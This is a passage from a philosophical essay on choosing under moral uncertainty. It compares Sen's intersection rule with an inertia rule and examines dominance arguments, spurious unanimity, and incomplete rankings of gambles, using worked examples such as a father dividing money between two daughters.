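| Give everything to Anna now | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Give everything to Beth now | 4 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Wait, then follow the correct standard | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

If delay lowered no scores, waiting would score 10 by both standards and rank above either gift in the intersection, so Sen's rule would also require it. If delay lowers each score by even one point, waiting is unranked against both gifts. Sen's rule then permits all three plans, and the inertia rule requires waiting only because it is the default. If the father had already told his bank to pay Anna next week, the inertia rule would require him to let the payment go through, and he would miss a chance to find out which standard is correct with little loss from the delay.

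The eviction makes premises 2 and 3 false. Money that arrives next year cannot save Anna's home, so the delay is itself irreversible, and by the standard of need it now loses 7 points. But the ranking by need is still Anna, waiting, Beth, and the ranking by desert is still Beth, waiting, Anna. The inertia rule therefore requires waiting with or without the eviction.

Someone who thought the two standards equally likely, and their scores comparable, would treat the cases differently. When delay does little harm, waiting averages 9 and either gift averages 7. With the eviction, waiting averages 6 and paying Anna averages 7. The argument for waiting therefore depends on how much is at stake, but the previous argument counted it as an advantage that the rule doesn't use this information.

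Premise 1 holds for the father by stipulation, but not for someone like Ashraf.

### A veto for each value

1. A group should not impose a loss on a member who has not consented to it.
2. Admissible orderings stand to one agent's choice as members stand to a group's.
3. Therefore an agent should not leave the default for an option that some admissible ordering ranks lower.

Even between people, premise 1 holds only within limits. Beth may be hurt if the money goes to Anna, but it is her father's money and she has no veto over it. A right to refuse consent protects what a person is already entitled to, so somebody has to settle those entitlements first.

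Premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument. Losing out makes a person's life go worse. But the father thinks that at most one of his standards is correct, and if bare equality is a mistaken standard, he wrongs nobody by ignoring it. The comparison between standards and people fits Ashraf's case better, since the city and the thousand lives both really matter. It fits a dispute between citizens better still, but there the claims belong to the citizens, not to their orderings.

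The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. If the default is A, keeping it follows v1 and overrides v2 and v3. So if every ordering has an equal claim, that is as much a reason against keeping the default as against changing it.

One advantage of a veto over a majority vote is that adding copies of a theory doesn't give it more influence. Under majority rule, v2 and v3, which are nearly alike, would outvote v1 whenever they agreed, and anyone could strengthen a theory by splitting it into several versions. Sen's rule shares this advantage because it uses the same intersection.

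One might instead count one option as at least as good as another if any ordering ranks it that way. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, contrast these two ways of using a set of probabilities. Requiring support from all of them preserves transitivity but gives up completeness, and requiring support from just one does the reverse. With the five options, the one-ordering rule violates transitivity. It makes C at least as good as D because of v1, and D at least as good as A because of v2, yet C is worse than A on every ordering. This is a good reason to build the ranking from unanimous comparisons, but not a reason to keep the default when the ranking has a gap.

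### Caution about uncertainty is not attachment to the default

Later decision theory uses a different kind of caution to rank the options that full agreement leaves unranked. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives an agent two rankings. The first contains the preferences she could convince others are right, and it ranks one option at least as high as another only if every probability in her set supports that. The second contains the preferences others could not convince her are wrong, and it is complete because she eventually has to choose.

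Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires the second ranking to keep every comparison in the first. Default to Certainty requires the second to place a sure option strictly above an uncertain one whenever the first does not rank the uncertain option at least as high. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given some background axioms, both conditions hold exactly when the second ranking orders options by their lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities.

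Suppose the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent, a ticket pays £100 if it rains, and the agent values money in proportion to its amount. The ticket is worth between £30 and £60 to her. She prefers it to a sure £20, since it is worth more than £20 at every probability in the range. It is worth more than a sure £40 at some of these probabilities and less at others, so she takes the £40.

This theory's default is a certain outcome, which need not be the status quo. If she owns the ticket and somebody offers her £40 for it, she sells under the cautious rule but keeps it under the inertia rule, because it might be worth £60. Bewley drew the same contrast using insurance. People who judge by the worst case would be very likely to buy it, while people with inertia might not. Anyone who defends the inertia rule as cautious therefore has to explain why caution means keeping the ticket.

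Caution is also an extra assumption. Gilboa and colleagues call their own caution condition much more demanding than Consistency, and acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case. Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, studies agents who cannot evaluate complicated gambles, and describes two ways to complete their ranking, both compatible with the incomplete one. A cautious agent values a complicated gamble as highly as the best simple gamble that never does better than it, while a reckless agent values it as highly as a simple gamble that never does worse.

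*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) describes agents who follow an even stricter rule, leaving the status quo only if the worst case for the new option is better than the best case for the old one. Given the scores of the five options, such an agent would not move from C to A, because A's worst score is 2 and C's best is 5, even though A scores higher than C in every column. Echenique and colleagues concede that such a rule may seem to settle very few decisions.

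None of this transfers easily to values. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the agent can rank all sure outcomes, but the father can't, even though he knows exactly what will happen if Anna gets the money. The nearest equivalent would be to choose the option with the highest worst score. This favours D among the five options, but it needs a common scale. Dividing every v1 score by ten changes no ordering, but the worst scores become 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for D, so the rule then favours A.

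Caution can also conflict with the hope of learning more. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, imagine a board of experts who each have a veto, with a worst-case rule to settle the choice when they disagree. In a version of their climate example, the experts agree on a one-third probability that climate sensitivity is low (little warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide). They disagree about how to divide the remaining two thirds between medium and high, though each gives both some chance. One policy succeeds if sensitivity is low or high, and another if it is medium or high. The second policy has a two-thirds chance of success whichever expert is right, while the first might have little more than one third, so the board chooses the second.

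Now suppose the board will learn next year whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies succeed. If it isn't, the first policy has at least a one-in-three chance of success and the second might have almost none, so the board will wish it had chosen the first. Bastianello and colleagues remove such regrets by adding experts to the board, but the larger board agrees on less.

### The rigorists

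Catholic theologians argued for generations over a rule much like full agreement. They asked what people may do when they are unsure whether a law forbids an act. They called the opinion that the law forbids it "safe", because anyone who abstains cannot break the law. The opposite opinion favoured "liberty". According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* (1911), an opinion was solidly probable if its arguments or its supporters could win the assent of many prudent people, so two contrary opinions could both be probable.

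In the late sixteenth century the Dominican Bartholomew Medina taught probabilism, the view that one may follow a probable opinion even if the opposing one is more probable, and most theologians soon agreed. Rigorists held instead, as Connell's *Rigorism* defines their view, that one may act for liberty only when the arguments for doing so are certain. John Sinnich, an Irish theologian at Louvain, held that even the most probable of probable opinions was not enough. His view is close to the inertia rule with abstaining as the default, because any doubt the agent cannot exclude blocks the act. Pope Innocent XI condemned laxism, which let people act on a slightly probable opinion, in 1679, and Pope Alexander VIII condemned Sinnich's proposition in 1690.

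An account on Catholic Answers maintains that neither extreme ever had serious support among Catholic theologians. According to *Catholic Moral Theology, 1550–1800*, however, rigorism was linked to Jansenism but distinct from it, and gradually spread through the whole Church. The condemnation therefore doesn't show that the view was marginal, and no papal decree could show that it was mistaken.

The probabilists' arguments are more useful. They argued against stricter rivals that a duty to exclude all danger of sin would lead straight to rigorism, and that weighing degrees of probability would put an intolerable burden on timid consciences. They also held that preserving liberty was reason enough to act when the law was uncertain. This last point affects what Sen's rule requires. If only avoiding sin matters, acting and abstaining tie on the lenient opinion, and abstaining is better on the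 strict one. Abstaining is then better in the intersection, so even Sen's rule requires it. If liberty has some value of its own, the lenient opinion ranks acting higher, the intersection leaves the pair unranked, and only the inertia rule still requires abstaining.

The probabilists kept stricter standards for some matters, including the validity of sacraments and the established rights of other people. The prevailing view was that someone who had certainly owed a debt but was unsure whether they had paid it had to pay at least a share in proportion to the doubt.

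Theologians on both sides of a later dispute appealed to the maxim that in doubt the possessor has the stronger position. The maxim favours the default, but they disagreed about what the default was. The followers of Alphonsus Liguori held that liberty was the possessor if people doubted whether a law had ever existed, and that the law was the possessor if they doubted whether it had lapsed. Probabilists replied that liberty was always the possessor, because a law presupposes free people to bind.

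### The default is an option too

The inertia rule has the same problem. The admissible orderings rank the default along with every other option, and where they disagree, nothing in them justifies favouring the default.

The preference for keeping the status quo may feel more reasonable than it is. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found in a series of experiments that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often, and that university staff showed a substantial bias toward it in their choices of health and retirement plans. These findings don't prove that any particular person was wrong to stay, but they do mean that the intuitive appeal of inertia is poor evidence for the rule.

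Sen discusses unanimity in the second chapter of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. He objects that requiring it for every change protects whatever already exists. Under such a rule, one slave owner could have preserved slavery by voting against abolition. The problem is less brutal for a single agent, but one admissible ordering can preserve a bad default in the same way.

Defenders of the default can reply that doing harm is worse than allowing it, as many people believe. But if an ordering includes this distinction, its ranking of the default already reflects it, so a further bonus for the default counts the distinction twice. The default is also not always a case of merely allowing something. If an agent's present plan is to demolish a house, the default is to demolish it, and changing the plan would leave the house alone.

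Reversibility is a better reason, but it favours whichever option is easier to undo. That option is the default when the father can keep his money in a safe account at little cost, but not when Anna is about to lose her home.

A default may also carry information. *On Deciding When to Decide* (Gilboa and Wang 2017) gives the example of an employee who knows little about pensions and reasonably accepts the default contribution, assuming that a benevolent administration set it to suit most people. In *Rational status quo* (Wang and Gilboa 2019), an agent keeps the status quo for as long as the theory that it is best does better than any rival theory. This reasoning defends many ordinary habits, but it treats the default's merit as a hypothesis to be dropped once the evidence favours a rival. The inertia rule would instead keep the default until no admissible ordering favoured it.

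The most persuasive reply is that the agent may lack the authority to decide between values. Suppose the father had left the £30,000 with a trustee, with instructions to hold it until both daughters were forty and to change the arrangement only if the change was plainly an improvement. A trustee who thinks that need matters more than desert should not act on that opinion. The default should be favoured in this case because the person entitled to choose it did so. This argument does not apply to the father himself, since the money is his. If the trustee had instead found the money in an account where nobody had meant to leave it, lacking authority would be a reason to ask for instructions, but would not by itself show that leaving the money there was right.

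## When moral theories agree: dominance arguments and their limits

The inertia rule treats agreement as necessary, since the agent may not leave the default without it. The claim that agreement is sufficient is separate. On this claim, if every admissible ordering ranks x at least as high as y, and some ordering ranks x higher, the agent should not choose y when x is available. Sen's rule also depends on this claim, since it excludes C in the five-option example only because all three orderings rank A above C. So if agreement among values were a poor guide to choice, both Sen's rule and the full-agreement rule would fail.

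Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty call this relation between x and y dominance. They describe an agent by her credence in each moral theory, her degree of belief in it from 0 to 1, and compare options by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to one theory. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) think there is an important objection to choosing an option that all the agent's theories forbid when they all permit another, even if the forbidden option is in fact the right one. Their claim is about choosing sensibly given what one believes, so unlike the argument from a guarantee, it does not require the correct ordering to be on the agent's list.

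Stated for complete orderings, the claim is hard to deny. The difficulties begin with theories that leave some options uncompared.

### Setting nihilism aside

Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that people can ignore moral nihilism when deciding what to do, even if they are almost certain it is true. Ross defines nihilism as the view that good and bad, right and wrong are illusions, and that no option is better than any other and no two are equally good.

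*Rejecting Supererogationism* (Tarsney 2018) quotes the central case. Ross can send a runaway trolley left or right. He has a credence of 0.01 in a moral theory on which left is better, and 0.99 in nihilism. The moral theory gives him a reason to send the trolley left. Nihilism gives him no reasons for anything, so nothing outweighs that reason, and left is the rational choice. The argument would work equally well if his credence in the moral theory were one in a million.

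The shared ranking needs some argument of this kind. A theory on which all options are equally good removes no comparisons from the ranking, because it makes every option at least as good as every other. But on nihilism, no option is at least as good as any other. If an agent added nihilism to her list and required every theory on the list to support each comparison, she would have no ranking left.

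### A cycle from three incomplete theories

Ross's argument seems to rely on a loose form of dominance, on which you should choose x over y if some theories you have credence in favour x and none favours y. In *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, MacAskill (2013) showed that this principle leads to cyclic preferences.

| Policy | Resulting population | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing (billions) | Environment |
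|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1 billion people at level 4, 1 billion at level 2 | 3 | 6 | damaged |
| P | 2 billion at level 2 | 2 | 4 | preserved |
| Q | 5 billion at level 2, 5 billion at level 1 | 1.5 | 15 | preserved |

The leader has some credence in each of three theories:

- T1 compares populations only if they are the same size, and then by average wellbeing. It ranks O above P and does not compare Q with either.
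- T2 values average wellbeing and the environment, but has no rate of exchange between them. It ranks P above Q, because the environment is the same and the average is higher. O has the highest average and the worst environment, so T2 does not compare it with the others.
- T3 values total wellbeing and equality, again with no rate of exchange. It ranks Q above O, because the total is larger and the gap between the best and worst off is smaller. P is perfectly equal but has the smallest total, so T3 does not compare it with the others.

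For each pair of policies, one theory favors one policy and the other two theories favor neither. Under the loose principle, the leader must therefore choose O over P, P over Q, and Q over O. Each policy is worse than another, so none is maximal, and the leader may not choose any of them.

Sen's intersection avoids the cycle. It ranks O at least as high as P only if every theory does, and T2 and T3 do not. The same is true of the other two pairs. All three pairs are unranked, so all three policies are maximal and the leader may choose any of them.

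The loose principle goes wrong because it treats a theory's failure to compare two options as the absence of any objection. T2 does not compare O with P, but it still counts the damage to the environment as a reason against O. If we replaced T2 with two complete orderings, one by average wellbeing and one by environment, the second would rank P above O. Donaldson and Weymark proved that every quasi-ordering is the intersection of some orderings, so we can always split an incomplete theory in this way, and the resulting orderings will disagree about any two options that the theory does not compare.

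Ross suggested a revision that takes account of such reasons. It favours an action if some theories give most reason for it and none gives any reason against it. T2 now counts against choosing O over P, while nihilism still counts against nothing. MacAskill replied that cycles return when the agent faces the options two at a time. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in a theory that gives her reasons only to make particular people better off, and 1 per cent confident in an egalitarian theory that compares all populations. She compares three:

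1. a fairly poor population with great equality
2. an entirely different set of people, just as poor on average and slightly less equal
3. the people in population 1, much richer but far less equal

Only the egalitarian theory gives her any reason to choose between populations 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, so she must choose 1 over 2 and 2 over 3. Between 1 and 3, the theory in which she has 99 per cent credence strongly favours 3. If she chooses 3, her choices form a cycle. If she chooses 1 to avoid the cycle, she follows the egalitarian theory, in which she has only 1 per cent credence.

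The same slip occurs outside the literature on moral uncertainty. The strong Pareto principle holds that one option is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, points out that many famous authors have written "not worse" instead of "at least as good". The two phrases are equivalent only when each person's ranking has no gaps. Otherwise, the "not worse" version is stronger, and Hedden shows that it makes betterness cyclical.

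### Counting nihilism as a tie

MacAskill's own principle, genuine dominance, is stricter. Under it, an agent should choose x over y if some of her theories favour x and all the others rank the two equally, which is what it means for x to be better than y in the intersection. Like the intersection, the principle produces no cycles. It does not support Ross, because nihilism does not rank the trolley's two directions equally.

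Tarsney tries to rescue Ross's argument with John Broome's definition of equality, which depends only on which things are better than which. As Tarsney quotes it, x is equal to y if neither is better than the other, anything better than y is also better than x, and y is better than anything that x is better than. If nihilism is true, nothing is better than anything else, so every pair of options meets these conditions trivially. All options are then equal under nihilism, and an agent can keep it on her list without losing any of her other comparisons.

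Tarsney holds that this change does not bring back MacAskill's cycle, but it does under the definition as he quotes it, because the last two conditions run in only one direction. On T2, no option is better than P, and O is not better than any option, so O counts as equal to P. The same holds on T3. Since T1 ranks O above P, the principle favours O over P. By similar reasoning, it favours P over Q and Q over O.

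The repair works if x and y count as equal only when exactly the same things are better than each of them, and each of them is better than exactly the same things. On T2, P is better than Q but O isn't, so O and P are no longer equal. No cycle can then arise as long as each theory's ranking is transitive.

The definition also has to cover all possible options, not only the available ones. If Ashraf could compare only saving Nineveh and saving a thousand lives, the definition would count them as equal. It no longer does once we include a slightly improved version of one of them, which is better than the original but still not better than the other option.

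Tarsney worries more about a thoroughgoing nihilism, on which only fundamental physical things exist and no claim about what anyone should do is true, including the dominance principle. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in this view can't consistently have more than 0.01 in the principle that is supposed to let her ignore it. Tarsney responds that some requirements of rationality apply to people whether or not they believe in them. He cites Brian Weatherson's argument that if a norm applied only to those who accepted it, anyone unsure of it would need a further norm for handling that uncertainty, and then another for that one. Tarsney leaves the question open, but Ross's argument is incomplete without an answer.

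### Gifts that may or may not be required

Tarsney is mainly interested in supererogatory acts, which are good but not required. Suppose a woman can spend $500 on a new television or give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that passes cash to poor people. She is 90 per cent confident that giving would be praiseworthy but optional, and 10 per cent confident that it is a duty. Buying the television is wrong if giving is a duty and permissible if giving is optional, though giving is the better act even then. She therefore risks acting wrongly only if she buys the television. Tarsney concludes that she is rationally required to give, although she thinks she probably has no duty to.

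This depends on the gift being better all things considered, not just morally. Tarsney argues that common sense agrees, since people admire someone who gives away 5 per cent of her pay and don't think her foolish or imprudent. He contrasts her with Ned Flanders of *The Simpsons*, who seems unreasonable when he gives a stranger his best suit. If the optional gift and the television were incomparable, neither MacAskill's principle nor Tarsney's version of it would apply.

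The case also shows that Sen's rule leaves no room for supererogation, even when the agent has no moral uncertainty. Suppose the woman were certain that giving is optional. Her only admissible ordering would still rank the gift above the television, so the gift would be the only maximal option and Sen's rule would require it. This happens because a ranking does not record whether an agent may choose the lower-ranked option.

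Tarsney's final principle does leave room for generosity to be optional. On the account of supererogation he finds most plausible, people can set aside certain reasons for generosity. If the woman buys the television, she has set those reasons aside, and the remaining ones favour the television. His principle therefore forbids an option only if some theory she has credence in would still give her more reason to choose the alternative *after* she had chosen that option. No theory meets this condition if she is certain that giving is optional, so she may buy the television, but one does if she has any credence that giving is a duty.

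On some theories of supererogation, people may act against the balance of their reasons. These theories directly contradict the dominance principle, so anyone who thinks one of them is more likely true than false should disbelieve the principle. Tarsney finds these theories less plausible than the corresponding kinds of nihilism.

Tarsney's argument could demand a lot, since it requires people to keep giving until giving more might be worse all things considered. He expects that point to come well before the one Peter Singer proposed, where giving more would hurt the giver as much as it helped the recipient. Tarsney thinks nobody would call it a mistake for a family earning $60,000 to give $1,000 a year. He is less sure that everyone would say the same of $10,000, even if it saved three lives a year.

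Other philosophers had already used dominance to argue against eating meat and against abortion, on the ground that abstaining is certainly permissible. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, replies that an agent should consider all her possible reasons, including self-interested ones. If there is no moral reason against eating meat, someone who enjoys it has most reason to eat it. The lenient theory then ranks eating meat above abstaining, while the strict theory ranks it below, so neither option dominates. MacAskill concludes that the dominance argument "will almost never apply". The probabilists argued similarly when they gave liberty a value of its own. Tarsney accepts the point about meat and abortion in his dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), and turns to giving because he thinks a dominance argument is more likely to succeed there.

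But the woman would also enjoy her television. Suppose she has a credence of 0.01 in ethical egoism, the theory that people have reason to pursue only their own interests. One of her theories then ranks the television above the gift, and strict dominance fails. Tarsney answers that many people have very little credence in egoism. But dominance as he has stated it is not a matter of degree, so any credence in egoism defeats it. He ends up treating dominance as a limiting case of a theory that weighs credences, because dominance otherwise requires a certainty that people rarely have.

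Dominance gives better guidance on where to give than on whether to give. In another of Tarsney's examples, a billionaire who donates $1 million a year to the local art museum could instead send the money to a health programme that saves lives in poor countries. The sacrifice is the same either way, so egoism ranks the two gifts equally and no longer blocks the dominance argument for the health programme. Only a theory that gives the museum a special claim to the money would block it, for instance because the billionaire had promised the donation.

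### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Agreement among all the orderings on a list may depend on mistakes that happen to support the same conclusion. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects that the Pareto principle does not distinguish between people who share a preference for the same reasons and people who share it for different reasons. He calls the second case spurious unanimity and argues that society should not feel bound by it. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

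The father could face a similar case. Suppose Anna and Beth both claim a cottage that their aunt left, and he could spend his £30,000 on taking the dispute to court. Compared with leaving things as they are, the winner would gain 4 and the loser would lose 6, including costs and bad feeling. His brother, who cares only about need, considers how Anna would fare and puts her chance of winning at 90 per cent. His neighbour, who cares only about desert, considers how Beth would fare and puts Beth's chance at 90 per cent. Each expects a gain of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6 = 3, so both tell him to go to court.

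| | If Anna has a 90% chance | If Beth has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by need (Anna's result) | +3 | −5 |
| Judged by desert (Beth's result) | −5 | +3 |

The brother's view is in the top left of the table and the neighbour's is in the bottom right. Their forecasts can't both be correct, and no single forecast would preserve their agreement. Going to court is better by the standard of need only if Anna's chance of winning is above 60 per cent, and by the standard of desert only if it is below 40. Between those figures, going to court is worse by both standards. If the father cares about his daughters equally, going to court is a bad idea whoever wins, since their results add up to −2 either way.

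An agreement can be sound even when the reasons for it differ. Need and desert give different reasons for preferring an equal split to losing the money to fees, but both daughters would in fact get something from the split, so it is no worse whichever standard is correct. The lawsuit is different because need could be the correct standard while Beth is the likelier winner. That combination counts against going to court, but neither adviser holds it.

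The father can guard against this by considering the standards and the forecasts separately. If he takes both standards and both forecasts seriously, he has four orderings, two of which oppose the lawsuit, so it is unranked against doing nothing. If he settles on one forecast first, he has two orderings, and they don't both support the lawsuit whichever forecast he chooses. Moral and political outlooks often come bundled with beliefs about how the world works, so an agent who takes whole outlooks as her admissible orderings may find agreement that disappears when she combines the values of one with the beliefs of another.

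Letting the people who disagree, or the planner who acts for them, have incomplete rankings does not help. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers a planner who must respect every unanimous preference among people with differing beliefs and sufficiently different tastes. Earlier theorems, including some of Mongin's, had shown that if everyone has complete rankings based on expected utility, the planner must follow one person and ignore the rest. Nakamura allows each ranking to have gaps and each person to regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. The planner must still give somebody's preferences no weight unless everyone shares at least one most plausible forecast, and the brother and the neighbour share no forecast. Even a slight difference in what people find most plausible can lead to this result.

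### Weights that change from option to option

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) present a case in which an agent rejects the option that all its moral theories rank higher. They argue that when an artificial agent combines moral theories, the weight of each should depend on how reliable it is in the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin in one room or an unconscious patient in another.

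The robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which uses rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. Both theories rank saving the insulin higher, by 1 to 0 and 4 to 3 respectively. But the robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever its score for an option depends on calculating consequences. They then rescale the credences for each option to add up to 1.

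Both scores for the insulin depend on such calculations, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, the two-level theory's score depends only on the rule "save lives where possible", so that theory keeps its full credence of 0.4, while the other theory's weight falls to 0.06. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.87 for the two-level theory and 0.13 for the other.

| | Insulin: score | Insulin: weight | Patient: score | Patient: weight |
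|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level theory | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot therefore saves the patient, although both theories rank the insulin higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put one option above another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same problem affects any method of combining theories that meets two conditions. First, if one theory's score for x is higher than another theory's score for y, some choice of weights must put x above y overall. Second, the context must be able to produce any pattern of weights. A weighted average meets the first condition, and multiplying credences as above meets the second.

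They explain the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, graduate admissions at Berkeley, women had the higher admission rate in each department but the lower rate overall, because women applied more often to departments that admitted few people. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the two options to men and women. The two-level theory gives both options high scores, like a department that admits most applicants, and saving the patient gets 87 per cent of its weight from that theory.

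Szabo and Modgil conclude that violating the principle is not really a problem and that the fault lies with methods that ignore context, but their analogy suggests the opposite. Someone who wants to know whether Berkeley's departments favoured men should look at each department, because the overall admission rates also depend on where people applied. Similarly, the robot's averages depend both on how good each option is and on which theory supplies most of its score. With any single set of weights, the insulin wins by exactly 1, because it wins by 1 on both theories.

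The reversal also depends on where the two-level theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of its scores leaves its ranking and margin unchanged, but the weighted averages become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, so the robot saves the insulin.

Their concern about reliability is still reasonable. The two-level theory's score of 4 for the insulin depends on the robot's rough prediction that the blockade will last. If the blockade is about to end, the correct score might be well below 3, and the theory would then favour the patient. In that case, the robot has made an unreliable estimate of what one theory recommends rather than found two theories that agree. It should represent its doubt as a range of possible scores for the insulin, some of which would rank the patient higher.

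## When the options are gambles

The robot in the burning hospital does not know how long the blockade will last, so saving the insulin is a gamble. Most real options are gambles too. An agent comparing two gambles can check whether every admissible ordering ranks the outcomes of one above the outcomes of the other. She can also check whether every ordering gives one a higher expected value, which is the average score of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two tests can give different results even when nobody disputes the probabilities.

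### Agreement on expected values

So far the intersection has needed only the order of the options on each standard, but that order isn't enough to rank gambles. In the five-option example, a fair coin toss between A and N averages 3 on v1, the same as D. If A scored 7 on v1 instead of 6, the order of the five options would stay the same, but the toss would average 3.5 and beat D. Each admissible ordering therefore needs a utility function, a set of scores whose gaps determine how it ranks gambles.

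In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what a complete ranking of gambles must be like for one such function to represent it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a parallel theory for people who cannot compare every pair, because he doubted that rationality requires them to. A single function cannot represent gaps, since of any two numbers one is always at least as high as the other. A set of functions can. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, gave conditions under which a ranking of gambles has this form:

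- Reflexivity and transitivity, as for every intersection.
- Independence: f is at least as good as g exactly when a chance p of f, and otherwise h, is at least as good as the same chance of g, and otherwise h. This holds for every gamble h and every p above zero.
- Continuity: if a series of gambles approaches f, another series approaches g, and each gamble in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then f is at least as good as g.

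Given these conditions, there is a set U of utility functions such that

f is at least as good as g exactly when E[u(f)] ≥ E[u(g)] for every u in U,

where E[u(f)] is the expected value of f on u. Dubra and colleagues prove this for any compact space of prizes, which includes every finite list. The ranking is then an intersection like Sen's, with each function supplying one complete ordering of the gambles. Bewley's theory has the same form, with many probabilities in place of many utilities.

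Continuity excludes some moral theories. A theory might hold, for example, that any chance of saving a life, however small, is better than £1. This violates continuity because the chance remains better than £1 as it shrinks towards zero, but a zero chance is worse than £1.

A ranking of gambles also determines the set U, apart from changes that affect no comparison, such as rescaling a function or adding Levi's weighted mixtures of functions already in the set. But the ranking of the five options was compatible with quite different sets of orderings.

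*Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets the functions as candidates that a person finds plausible for her own preferences, and the incomplete ranking as the preferences she is confident about. An agent who is uncertain about values instead starts with the functions and derives the ranking from them. If she derives it by comparing expected values, she is committed to Independence, even if she has not considered it.

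### Hare's sugar

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considered people who have no preference between two things and still have none after a small improvement to either. To adapt his puzzle to the father and his daughters, suppose the father has set aside bare equality and will send all the money to one daughter. A cheque to Anna scores 10 by need and 4 by desert, and a cheque to Beth scores 4 by need and 10 by desert. A fair coin decided which cheque went in which of two sealed envelopes, and he can post only one. The left envelope also holds a small bonus for whoever receives it, worth 1 by either standard.

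| Envelope | If heads (need, desert) | If tails (need, desert) | Expected by need | Expected by desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Anna and bonus (11, 5) | Beth and bonus (5, 11) | 8 | 8 |
| Right | Beth (4, 10) | Anna (10, 4) | 7 | 7 |

The left envelope has the higher expected value by both standards. Yet the prizes in the two envelopes are unranked however the coin landed. The choice was between (11, 5) and (4, 10) if it landed heads, and between (5, 11) and (10, 4) if it landed tails. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the agent cannot see which prize comes with the bonus.

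One argument for posting the left envelope does not depend on the averages. If the two sides of the coin were reversed for the right envelope, it would hold Anna's cheque on heads and Beth's on tails. The left envelope is better than this reversed envelope however the coin lands, because it holds the same cheque plus the bonus. The coin is fair, so the reversal should not matter to him, and the left envelope must also be better than the original right envelope.

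This is an application of stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can pair each slice of its probability with an equal slice of the other's, so that its outcome is at least as good in every pair and better in at least one. A critic could object that reversing the coin is harmless only when the prizes are comparable. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) answers with an argument that starts from comparable prizes. The argument uses a third prize, which in the father's case could be losing the money to fees. That is worse than either cheque by both standards. The four gambles below depend on three equally likely states.

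| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Anna | Beth | fees |
| G2 | fees | Beth | Anna |
| G3 | Beth | fees | Anna |
| G4 | Beth | Anna | fees |

Each row swaps two entries of the row above. One of the two is always the loss to fees, so the father can compare them, and he should not care which equally likely state brings the bad result. He should therefore be indifferent between G1 and G2, between G2 and G3, and between G3 and G4, and so, by transitivity, between G1 and G4. G1 and G4 differ only in that Anna and Beth are swapped between states 1 and 2, so that swap should not matter to him either. The argument also uses the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Anyone who rejects the starting point must care which side of a fair coin brings a prize even when the prizes are fully comparable, which is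 hard to accept.

The argument for permitting either envelope is that if the father could look inside, he would not prefer the contents of the left one, however the coin landed. He already knows this, so it is strange to require him to post the left envelope. Miriam Schoenfield objected in 2014 that such a requirement makes people choose an option they are certain will bring no improvement in value, and called this an "expected-value fetish". Doody, in *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, similarly rejects the view that people must choose the option with the best prospects.

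Knowing how one will feel after looking doesn't always show how one should feel now. Suppose both envelopes held Anna's cheque and a coin decided which one had the bonus. The father would know that he won't be indifferent between them once he looks, but he should be indifferent now. Francis and Gustafsson use a case like this to show that people shouldn't always adopt attitudes they know they would have with full information.

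They also show that treating an unranked state as neutral and letting the other states decide produces a cycle. A+ is Anna's cheque with the bonus, and A and B are the plain cheques. Over three equally likely states, the first gamble gives A+, B, A; the second gives A, A+, B; and the third gives B, A, A+. The first is better than the second in one state and unranked against it in the other two. The same is true of the second against the third, and of the third against the first, so each gamble counts as worse than another. MacAskill's cycle of population policies arose from the same mistake of treating a missing ranking as no objection.

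The outcomes themselves do give the father a reason to post the left envelope. By need, the left envelope is 7 better if the coin landed heads and 5 worse if it landed tails. By desert, it is 5 worse on heads and 7 better on tails. The two standards disagree about which envelope is better however the coin landed, but by each standard the possible gain is larger than the equally likely loss.

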